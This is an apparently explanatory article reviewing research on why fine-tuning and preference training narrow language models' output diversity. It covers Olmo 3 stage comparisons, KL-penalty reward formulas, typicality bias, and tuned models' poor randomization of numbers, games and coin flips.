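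The 93 percent that RL-Zero retained partly reflects how little that training changed the model. The RL-Zero versions solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, picked the RL-Zero versions' stories over the base model's about half the time, and the final Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that improved the model as much as full post-training does might also remove more variety.

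### Data or method?

Karouzos and colleagues point to the composition of the training data to explain why Think and Instruct lost their variety at different stages, even though both went through the same types of training in the same order. Think's SFT examples came from only two teachers, whose answers probably resembled each other, so a model that imitated them would narrow too. DPO can remove little variety if SFT has already removed most of it, but Instruct had more left than Think after SFT.

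The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because the figure of −38 for Instruct's SFT combines two steps. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and that Think model had already lost 62 percent of the base model's variety. Instruct's own SFT stage then raised variety by 24 points, and the next two steps lowered it by 23 and 5 points.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can widen a model's output as well as narrow it, at least when the output has already narrowed. On TruthfulQA, Instruct's SFT raised embedding diversity from 0.119 to 0.327, almost back to the base model's 0.353. More errors could cause such a rise, and Instruct's SFT did lower accuracy on algebra problems from 76 to 56 percent. But diversity among the correct algebra answers also rose, from 0.051 to 0.110, compared with 0.119 for the base model.

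It is unclear which feature of the data was responsible. The Instruct examples came from more sources, but they also left out written reasoning and included calls to software tools. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own, and they recommend testing changes to the data directly. One such test would be to train two copies of the base model on the same number of examples in the same format, one on answers from two teachers and the other on answers from many.

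In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the sources of model-written fine-tuning data and found that diverse sources can reduce the collapse and preserve more of the breadth of a model's output.

However, more varied SFT data may not be enough to keep the final model varied. Think and Instruct narrowed by different routes but kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38 and 34 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up. Two related model lines are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because they share a base model and the first round of SFT, and their DPO data used many of the same prompts.

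### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Training can reduce variety without removing anything useful. Suppose a base model answers a math problem 16 times and gives eight identical correct answers and eight different wrong ones. If training fixes all the errors, the 16 answers become identical, but the model has lost no correct way to solve the problem.

To separate real narrowing from the removal of errors, the researchers used tasks where a program could check the answers, and measured diversity among all the answers and among only the correct ones. The fall in diversity among correct answers, divided by the fall among all answers, gives the share of the loss that is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

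The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied widely by task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83.4 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions such as length limits), 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and below 10 percent on HumanEval.

The published averages do not reproduce the reported figures for IFEval and MBPP. On IFEval, the final Think model's diversity fell by 0.153 among all answers and by 0.146 among correct ones, so real narrowing accounts for 95 percent of the loss. For Instruct, the share is 91 percent. On MBPP, the same calculation gives 65 percent for Think and 62 percent for Instruct, while the reported share is 38 percent. That is about the share left for removed errors, so the researchers may have swapped the two, though that would not explain the difference on IFEval.

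A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure for MBPP. The researchers broke each correct program into small fragments of code and gave the programs a higher score the fewer fragments they shared. On MBPP the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53, which fits the small share of real narrowing there.

In all these comparisons, diversity among correct answers is defined only for problems a model solves at least twice, so the base model's average may cover fewer and easier problems than the tuned model's. That difference could explain part of the measured narrowing, or the lack of it.

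The distinction also matters for RL-Zero, because a high diversity score across all answers can hide some narrowing among the correct ones. One version, trained longer on code, solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Its answers overall were slightly more diverse than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct answers were less diverse (0.07 against 0.12).

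### Answers without written reasoning

Perhaps Think's answers are alike because the model reasons at length before each one and tends to reach the same conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so the model had to answer at once. If the reasoning had caused the lack of variety, removing it should have made the answers more varied.

Switching off the reasoning did not restore diversity on most tasks. Diversity stayed at 0.05 on GSM8K, rose from 0.09 to 0.10 on the questions about values and from 0.20 to 0.25 on stories, and fell by about half on HumanEval. Accuracy dropped on several tasks, including by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights, and that switching off the reasoning never restores diversity.

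Their own scores for summaries contradict the word "never". Without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on one of the two sets of news articles. The summaries also became much worse. On those news articles, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 98 percent of the time with reasoning, but only 50 percent of the time without it. The added variety may therefore come largely from poor summaries, but the researchers did not measure diversity among good summaries alone, so this is unconfirmed.

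### Why do the studies blame different stages?

Between them, other researchers have blamed all the main stages. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Peeperkorn and colleagues compared the stages of OLMo and OLMo 2 on story writing and found that DPO reduced diversity the most. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang and colleagues found that diversity fell early in SFT. As their models became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, they quickly became less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues blame the reward-based step for the collapse in creative tasks.

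The type of task can't fully explain these disagreements. In Olmo 3, SFT removed about half of the variety in stories and DPO removed less than a tenth. *Mind the Gap* found the opposite ranking for earlier models from the same developer. Different SFT data could cause this reversal, since DPO can remove only the variety that SFT has left. Different measures and prompts could also contribute. A claim that one stage is the main cause in one model is therefore hard to apply to another, even if the two have similar names and the same sequence of stages.

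Studies disagree about reinforcement learning partly because they tested different kinds of training. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the small changes at that stage are weak evidence about RLHF. A mathematics checker gives full marks to every correct solution, however unusual, while a reward model can score one good summary above another. Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF with a reward model fitted to human judgements and found a large loss of variety. This is evidence that RLHF can narrow the output, but the Think results show that a model can lose most of its variety during SFT, before any preference stage.

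Like other measures of longer texts, these scores can't be converted into a distance from uniform on the number task. If sixteen replies used the same short sentence but each gave a different number, their embeddings could still be very similar. The number results for Tulu follow a similar pattern, with much of the skew already present after SFT and more after DPO, but they come from a different family of models.

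Comparing the Olmo 3 versions would be more direct, but Karouzos and colleagues did not ask them for random numbers. The step from Think's SFT to Instruct's would be especially informative because it restored variety in longer texts. If that step also made the random numbers more evenly distributed, the two kinds of narrowing would be more likely to have a common cause.

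## Why would fine-tuning concentrate answers that are equally good?

Comparing the stages of training shows when a model loses variety, but doesn't explain why. Suppose a contractor is rating replies to a request for a random number between 1 and 10, and the model answers 7. A model that chose evenly would give this answer one time in ten, and a model with a fixed habit would give it every time. The contractor sees the same 7 in either case and has no reason to rate it differently. Rating one reply at a time therefore can't discourage the habit, but it doesn't obviously encourage it either. Something else must cause the narrowing, and researchers have proposed small differences in reward, a preference for familiar text, chance during training, and overconfidence learned from examples.

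### The best answer, not a sample

The commenter on janus's post who defended giving the best answer every time used the example of a user asking whether a claim is true. If the model gives the claim a probability of 80 percent, the assistant should reply "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" the rest. The commenter doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to do this and expected it to say "Yes" every time.

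On this view, fine-tuning largely teaches a model to give the answer that greedy decoding would pick, because that answer is most likely to be correct or reasonable. The model then also does this when a user asks for a random number, even if nobody rated answers to such requests. This would explain why tuning has such a strong effect on a rare kind of prompt. The commenter expected much the same result from scaling up all the logits, which is what lowering the temperature does, but thought fine-tuning did something slightly more sophisticated.

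The commenter also saw a limitation in the reward model. It scores one reply to one prompt, so the score can't depend on how often the language model gives that reply, although people sometimes care about this. The expected reward, Σ P(n) R(n), is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. Varying the answers therefore can't raise the expected reward above that of always giving the top-scoring answer, even if the raters would have liked some variety.

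Developers may choose the strength of the KL penalty in the same way. Another participant in the discussion noted that OpenAI had compared penalty settings for WebGPT, a question-answering model, by having people judge how factual its answers were. A test like this gives developers no reason to pick a setting that preserves variety. The participant suggested showing raters three answers from each model when the task calls for ideas. *MaD-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, with rewards that depend on how often each kind of answer appears in a group of replies.

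### What equal rewards should do

The single-reply reward doesn't by itself predict a collapse. RLHF with a KL penalty adjusts the model's distribution P to maximise

J(P) = Σ P(n) R(n) − β KL(P, Q)

Here R(n) is the reward for answering n, KL(P, Q) is the divergence from the reference model Q, where this stage of training starts, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible P has a simple form:

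P*(n) = Q(n) exp(R(n)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best choice, we can move the reward inside the divergence's logarithm and rewrite the objective as

J(P) = β ln Z − β KL(P, P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals P*, so any other distribution scores lower. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this identity to describe training with a KL penalty as matching a target distribution rather than only maximizing reward. DPO's loss is derived from the same formula, so the argument applies to both main forms of preference fine-tuning.

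Dividing the new probability of one answer by that of another removes Z:

P*(a) / P*(b) = [Q(a) / Q(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

If both answers get the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio doesn't change. A reference model that chose evenly among ten numbers would still do so after training, and the lopsided model would still answer 7 with a probability of 0.55. This holds for any penalty strength above zero. If some replies, such as refusals, get no reward, training with a weak penalty removes most of them and divides their probability among the valid numbers in proportion to what each already had.

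If rewards were exactly equal and training were perfect, preference fine-tuning would not change the spread of random numbers. Any narrowing seen after this stage must come from unequal rewards, imperfect training, or an earlier stage that had already narrowed the reference model.

### Small gaps in reward

A reward model need not give "7" and "3" exactly the same score. The formula turns differences in reward into much larger differences in probability. In the table, ten numbers start out equally likely, and one gets a higher reward than the other nine, which are tied.

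| Advantage of the favoured number | Its probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| β | 0.23 |
| 2β | 0.45 |
| 4β | 0.86 |
| 8β | 0.997 |

A reward gap of 4β can reflect only a slight preference among raters. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If β is 0.05, which is within the range that Kirk and colleagues tried, the gap is 0.2, and raters would prefer the favoured number to any one of the others 55 percent of the time. Noise in the ratings could easily produce such a preference, but perfect training would turn it into a model that gives the favoured number 86 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that developers use the reward without rescaling it.

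In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this amplification to argue that, with common settings, even perfect training would often concentrate a model's distribution on a single type of answer. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Better optimisation would not prevent this, because the collapsed distribution is the correct solution to the problem the developers set.

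In GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, the number of peaks in a distribution that survive fine-tuning depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty, the gaps in reward and the probabilities in the reference model. Some researchers had instead blamed the penalty's direction. The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order, and the usual order has a reputation for making a model concentrate on one peak and miss the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation comes from cases where the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either order.

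They also count equal rewards as a cause of collapse, but whether that's right depends on the definition of collapse. If a model starts out 15 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, training with equal rewards leaves it 15 times as likely, as their simulation confirmed. They call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer ends up with a high probability, so by their definition the result isn't diverse. The number experiments instead test whether a tuned model's answers are less even than its base model's. Equal rewards don't make the answers less even, so only gaps in reward can explain a loss of variety.

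A difference in reward can also change which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a probability nearly seven times lower in the reference model. According to the formula, the lower-reward answer remains more likely if β is above about 0.13, and the higher-reward answer becomes more likely below that. In their simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

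### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. This could make raters consistently favour one of several equally good answers. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Their proposed remedy, asking the model for several answers with probabilities, depends partly on this explanation.

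They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and add it to the reward:

R(n) = true quality of n + α ln Q(n)

The weight α is positive if raters favour typical text. (The full version also has a noise term.) When the answers have the same true quality, putting this reward into the formula for the best P gives

P*(n) ∝ Q(n)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Training therefore raises every probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose the base model gives 7 a probability of 0.15 and each of the other nine numbers about 0.094. The probability of 7 rises to 0.22 at a power of 2, 0.53 at a power of 5, and 0.92 at a power of 10. If the base model gave every number the same probability, the probabilities would stay equal at any power, because no answer would be more typical than the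 others.

This is a special case of the reward gap. In the example, a power of 5 gives 7 a reward advantage of about 1.9β over every other number. The bias explains where that advantage comes from and why it favours an answer that was already more likely. It also explains how a slight human-like preference in a base model could become a strong one after tuning.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They used two large base models to measure how typical each reply was, then tested whether raters had found the more typical reply in each pair more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so they are very unlikely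 to be due to chance.

The estimate is less conclusive about what causes the bias, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, organisation or tone. If clearer replies are also more probable under a base model, some of the measured bias is a preference for clarity, which developers would want to keep.

The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a one-token answer such as 7 these are the same, and an α of 0.57 gives a power of 5 when β is about 0.14. For a 100-token reply, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole reply, which gives a power of only 1.04. The effect could be strongest for bare numbers, but the ratings don't show whether people have any typicality bias about them.

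Typicality bias is also a claim about human raters, but developers now build many preference pairs from the answers of larger and smaller models, as Olmo 3's developers did. A larger model's answers might be more typical as well as better, but we can't determine that from HelpSteer.

### Drift among answers with the same reward

Training can also concentrate the answers when there is no preference among them, particularly without a KL penalty. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. They considered REINFORCE, which makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They proved that without a KL penalty, and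 with small enough steps, both algorithms eventually make the model give the same good answer every time, and that which answer this is depends partly on luck.

Suppose that in one step of their simplified GRPO, the model gives eight replies to a request for a number: three 7s, four other numbers that appear once each, and a refusal. Each number earns a reward of 1 and the refusal earns 0, so the average is 0.875, and each number's reward is 0.125 above it. The algorithm reinforces 7 three times, so the logit of 7 rises three times as much as that of a number that appeared once. The logits of numbers that didn't appear stay the same. This makes 7 more likely to appear often in the next group too.

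If the model had not refused, all eight rewards would have equalled the average and GRPO would have changed nothing. This form of drift therefore happens only when some replies are bad. REINFORCE doesn't compare rewards with an average, so it reinforces whatever it samples even when every reply is good. Random differences in which answers get sampled then compound, as they did in the model-collapse example.

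Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, removed chance from the analysis and still found a drift. They modelled training as a smooth process that raises the average reward, with a separate logit for each answer. For any two answers a and b, the logarithm of P(a)/P(b) then changes at the rate

P(a) A(a) − P(b) A(b)

where A is an answer's reward minus the current average. Two numbers with the same reward have the same A, so whenever A is positive the more likely number pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which the rich get richer. In one experiment, they trained a model on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO concentrated on one of them, even with a bonus for exploring.

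The same equation shows that the loop is weak when nearly every reply earns the top reward. Suppose 20 percent of replies are refusals that earn nothing, and every number earns 1. The average reward is 0.8, so A is 0.2 for every number. If 7 has a probability of 0.12 and 3 has 0.08, their log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008. When only 1 percent of replies are refusals, a gap of the same size grows at one-twentieth of that rate. If every possible reply earns the same reward, A is zero and there is no drift.

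Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable under this kind of training and that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty. That claim is too strong, because the penalty changes the objective that the equation describes. Dang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE with a KL penalty keeps the good answers in their original proportions, which agrees with the formula for the best P.

The penalty may still fail in practice, because a real model can't always represent that distribution. Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible replies, three of them valid. Ideal training would give the valid replies probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the model can represent only two other distributions. The first is within 0.07 of the ideal in total variation distance, but 7 percent of its replies are invalid. The second puts 88 percent of its probability on one valid reply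 and is 0.54 from the ideal, but only 2 percent of its replies are invalid. By Dymetman's formula, the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, so a weak penalty favours the model that makes fewer mistakes, even if it has lost almost all its variety.

Some newer methods narrow the output even in theory. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a correct answer and then guides the original model's training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that this can make the more common of two equally correct answers even more likely relative to the other, because the answer shown to the copy is more likely to resemble the common one. In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both with any KL penalty above zero, whereas self-distillation collapsed onto one however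 strong the penalty was.

These results are easier to apply to mathematics than to random numbers. Many attempts at a hard problem fail, so the successful ones receive rewards well above the average, which can cause a lot of drift. By contrast, almost any number is an acceptable reply to a request for a random one, and such requests are probably rare in this kind of training. The proofs also treat each answer's logit as independent, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics could affect which numbers it picks in ways the proofs don't cover.

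### Narrowing without any reward

SFT has no reward, but it can still narrow a model's answers if the training examples are alike. As in pretraining, the model learns to match the frequencies in its data.

Fine-tuning may narrow a model's answers even when the examples are evenly spread. Suppose ten differently worded requests have ten different answers, one for each number. A model that treated them as the same question would do best by giving every number a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 2.30 nats. But a large model can distinguish the wordings, so it can lower the loss almost to zero by memorising the answer to each request. The loss doesn't distinguish arbitrary answers from correct ones. When a user words the request in a new way, the model may give a high probability to the answer from the most similar example.

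Dang and colleagues demonstrate this kind of overconfidence in a much simpler model that sorts points into two groups. If d is the right group's logit minus the wrong group's, the loss on a point is ln(1 + e^−d). Raising d from 2 to 5 raises the probability of the right group from 0.88 to 0.993 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.007. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so even after the model sorts every training point correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. With continued training, its probabilities on new points also moved towards 0 or 1, including on points it got wrong.

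The researchers suspect that something similar happens in language models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for ten passes over 30,000 math examples, and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at several points in training. The solutions became more alike in their final answers, sequence of arithmetic steps and meaning, until the model put most of its probability on one line of reasoning for each problem.

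This explanation fits the Tulu results, in which SFT alone made the random numbers much more skewed. It also fits the large loss of variety during SFT in Olmo 3's Think line. But it implies that SFT on varied examples can widen the output of a model that has already collapsed, which appeared to happen at the start of Olmo 3's Instruct line.

### Testing the theories on the numbers

The number experiments can test the typicality bias explanation. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them but keeps their order, so the base model's most likely number should still be the most likely after tuning. Scaling up all the logits has the same effect.

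For the range 1 to 30, this prediction usually fails. The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari measured. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 should also make the leading number more probable, but 17 led in six of the 15 base models, and tuning made it less probable in four of them.

| Model | P(17), base | P(17), tuned | Most likely number, tuned |
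|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.199 | 0.957 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.057 | 0.070 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.084 | 0.035 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.093 | 0.009 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.003 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.178 | 0.0004 | 15 |

The results for 1 to 10 fit sharpening better, because 7 is usually the most likely answer both before and after tuning. A base model that has learned the human preference for 7 already has a clear favourite for tuning to sharpen. On the wider range, many base models favour their top number only slightly. The base version of OLMo-2-7B gave 19 a probability of 0.045 and 17 a probability of 0.038, so a reward advantage of less than 0.2β would be enough to put 17 ahead.

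Sharpening may also explain only some of the groups of numbers that tuned models avoid. Base models already chose the endpoints only about a third as often as other numbers, and raising the base probabilities to a power of about 9 would be enough to make the endpoints as rare as they are in tuned models. But sharpening can't easily explain why tuned models avoid round numbers. On the range 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 close to their fair share and other multiples of 5 slightly more. A moderate power would change the share of multiples of 10 only a little and would tend to raise the share of other multiples of 5, yet tuned models avoided both groups. These are medians across different models, so the comparison is rough, but tuning seems to have introduced a bias against round numbers that was not in the base distribution.

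The base and tuned models were given different prompt formats, which weakens the test. A base model might have had a different favourite in the chat format, and tuning could then have sharpened that favourite without changing the ranking of the answers. This is quite plausible for a model with a nearly flat distribution, such as OLMo-2-7B. It's harder to believe for Qwen3-1.7B, where the probability of 17 fell by a factor of more than 400, but only a test with identical prompts could rule it out. Janus's Python experiment is also evidence against a uniform sharpening.

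Ansari's pairs also leave out the checkpoint between SFT and preference fine-tuning. SFT could have replaced the base model's favourite with one from the example answers, and preference fine-tuning could then have sharpened the new favourite. In that case, typicality bias would have had an effect at the later stage, even though the final favourite differed from the base model's. But if the prompt format was not responsible for the changed favourites, they do rule out sharpening of the base distribution as the whole explanation.

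Unequal rewards can explain why a model's favourite number changes, but they can explain almost any other change too, because some set of rewards would produce any tuned distribution that gives every number some probability. In gemma-3-4b, the base model gave 5 a probability of 0.060 and 17 a probability of 0.031, while the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. If the KL formula described the whole of this change, the reward for 17 would have to exceed the reward for 5 by at least 8.5β. With β at 0.05, that difference would correspond to raters preferring 17 to 5 about 60 percent of the time. This isn't implausible if 17 looks more random to people than 5 does, but checking it would require Google's penalty and reward scores.

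If the favourites instead came from drift, which is a matter of luck, training the same model again with a different random seed should sometimes produce a different favourite. Luck could explain why tuned models favour such different numbers when picking from 1 to 30, but not why models from different developers nearly all avoid round numbers. Shared habits like this suggest that the developers' training has something in common, such as similar example answers or raters with similar tastes.

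Researchers could test whether the habit of answering 17 comes from the SFT examples or from the reward by using an open model whose developers have released the reward model and the SFT checkpoint. They would score each number from 1 to 30 as a reply to the same request, then compare the scores with how much preference fine-tuning changed each number's probability. If the scores were nearly tied and the SFT checkpoint already favoured 17, the examples would be the more likely source. If the SFT checkpoint was still fairly even and 17 scored several β higher than the other numbers, the reward would be the more likely source.

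## Can a model with a flatter distribution randomise on request?

A model whose answers are well spread may still fail to produce a requested distribution, or a sequence in which each number is independent of the one before it.

Measures of spread can miss this kind of failure. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with a target using a collision ratio, which is the chance that two independent answers from the model match, divided by the same chance for the target. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates too much variety. If the target is a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the chance that two tosses match is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that answered heads half the time would have a ratio of 0.86, which indicates too much variety. But a model that answered heads only 30 percent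 of the time would have a ratio of 1, even though it favoured the wrong side.

Tuned models can also be too varied in practice. Skobelev and colleagues compared four of them with people who had solved the same programming problems. Before any further training, the ratio of the models' variety to the people's ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than the people did.

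### Ten numbers in one reply

West and Potts also asked the Llama 3.1 models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single reply. The tuned models that had heavily favoured 7 when asked for one number spread their ten numbers much more evenly. The table gives chi-squared for the combined totals. For a fair generator, chi-squared averages about 10.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
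|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

The smaller base model still scored far better than its tuned versions, but all three larger Tulu models scored better than their base model. On totals alone, tuning had made the larger models better at producing random numbers.

West and Potts also counted the repeats in each sequence, and by this measure the tuned models looked less random. The most common count was three for Python's random number generator and for both base models, but zero for every tuned model. A fair generator drawing ten numbers from eleven possibilities produces a sequence with no repeats only about once in 650 attempts.

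A sequence can contain each number equally often and still not be random, because randomness also requires that earlier numbers give no information about later ones. A program that counted from 0 to 10 over and over would produce each number equally often, but anyone could predict the next one. A model that never repeats a number is less obviously predictable, but after nine different numbers only two remain, so a guess at the tenth is right half the time instead of one time in eleven.

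Avoiding repeats also lowers chi-squared. If a model chose each set of ten numbers at random but never repeated one within a set, its chi-squared would average about 1, far below a fair generator's 10. A lower score therefore does not always mean better randomness, and some of the larger Tulu models' advantage over their base model probably comes from avoiding repeats.

West and Potts also plotted how often each number appeared at each of the ten positions. The base and Tulu-SFT models showed little pattern, but the numbers the other tuned models produced depended heavily on position. Tulu-SFT's repeats were also the second closest to a fair generator's, after the base model's. In the Tulu recipe, the stages after SFT therefore made the sequences more predictable, even though they lowered chi-squared from 21.8 to 18.3 at 70 billion parameters.

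People avoid repeats too, a habit psychologists have documented for decades. West and Potts cite Wagenaar's 1972 survey of the research. A sequence with no repeats looks more random to most people than one with three repeats.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in a newer tuned model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they asked it for numbers from 0 to 9 in several ways. When it wrote a long list in one reply, the counts of each digit were sometimes reasonably even, but in some lists the values repeated every ten places. When the researchers requested one number at a time and showed the model all its previous answers, the counts were again fairly even, but it tended to move away from its recent choices. When they showed it only the last answer, it mostly switched between 7 and either 1 or 2.

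### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

Predictability is a disadvantage in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent who knows this will always play paper, and the player will lose 50 percent of rounds, tie 30 percent and win 20 percent. A player who chooses each move with probability one third will, on average, win as often as they lose, whatever the opponent does.

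West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that, before every round, estimated the model's most likely move from its next-token probabilities and played the move that beats it. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The net score is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

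| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in both games at both sizes. Their lead over Tulu-SFT was small in rock-paper-scissors but more than 40 points in hide-and-seek.

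The base models still fell well short of uniform play. Because the opponent always counters the model's most likely move, a model's loss rate is roughly the average probability of that move. The base models lost 48 and 49 percent of their rock-paper-scissors rounds, compared with 33 percent for a uniform player. In hide-and-seek, the seeker found them 33 and 25 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a uniform player.

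A base model predicts what a player would write next, which doesn't require every move to be equally likely. The opponent is also unusually strong because it reads the model's probabilities in each round. It can exploit a preference for rock in one round and for paper in the next, even if the two cancel out over the whole game. A human opponent would have to infer these preferences from the moves, and would probably win less often.

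The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to people gaining confidence after a good result. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. In some rounds, the larger Llama-Instruct model was almost certain to play one particular move.

The best strategy in both games is uniform, so a model could play perfectly without adapting to the rules. Unequal payoffs would make the test harder. If the seeker earned twice as many points for finding the model in the attic, the model's best strategy would be to hide there half as often as in any other place. A model that always spread its choices evenly would then lose points.

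Stating the ideal strategy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. If a model did this, even an attacker who knew how often it chose each server would succeed only 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70 percent of the time and server B nearly all the rest, so an attack on either of the other two would have succeeded 99.9 percent of the time.

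### Coin flips

*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), an early study by Hopkins, Renda and Carbin, found that language models systematically favoured certain numbers when the distribution should have been uniform, according to Zhao, Du and Wang's *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026).

Psychologists have long studied the coin flips people invent, which makes it easier to compare models with people on this task. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) tested six tuned models on single flips and on sequences of 20. At a temperature of 1, with the prompt "Flip a fair coin", the proportion of heads ranged from 81 percent for a Qwen model to 100 percent for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma. People have a similar bias and begin about 80 percent of their invented sequences with heads.

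In their sequences of eight flips, the models switched between heads and tails too often. Eight fair flips average 3.5 switches, but most of the models averaged around five, even at high temperatures. That is about 70 percent of the possible switches, compared with about 60 percent for people. The models also produced too few long runs, and most of their sequences were easier to predict than human ones.

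The format of the reply could reverse this habit. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65 percent of the time when it separated its flips with spaces, but only 38 percent of the time when it wrote them as one unbroken string. A fair coin would switch 50 percent of the time. A reliable method of simulating a coin would not depend on spacing, so the layout of the answer evidently influenced the flips more than the request for fairness did.

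Van Koevering and Kleinberg did not test base models, so their results don't show whether tuning caused these patterns. But they show that a balanced total of heads and tails is weak evidence of a fair coin, because constantly switching between the two also balances the total.

### One reply or a thousand requests

Zhao and colleagues tested requests for specific distributions on a larger scale, with 11 tuned models and 15 distributions. These included a uniform distribution, a bell curve and a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. For each distribution, they either asked for 1,000 values in one reply or made 1,000 separate requests for one value. They tested whether the values could plausibly have come from the requested distribution. A perfect sampler would pass each test about 99 percent of the time.

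| Model | Passed, one reply | Passed, separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 0% |
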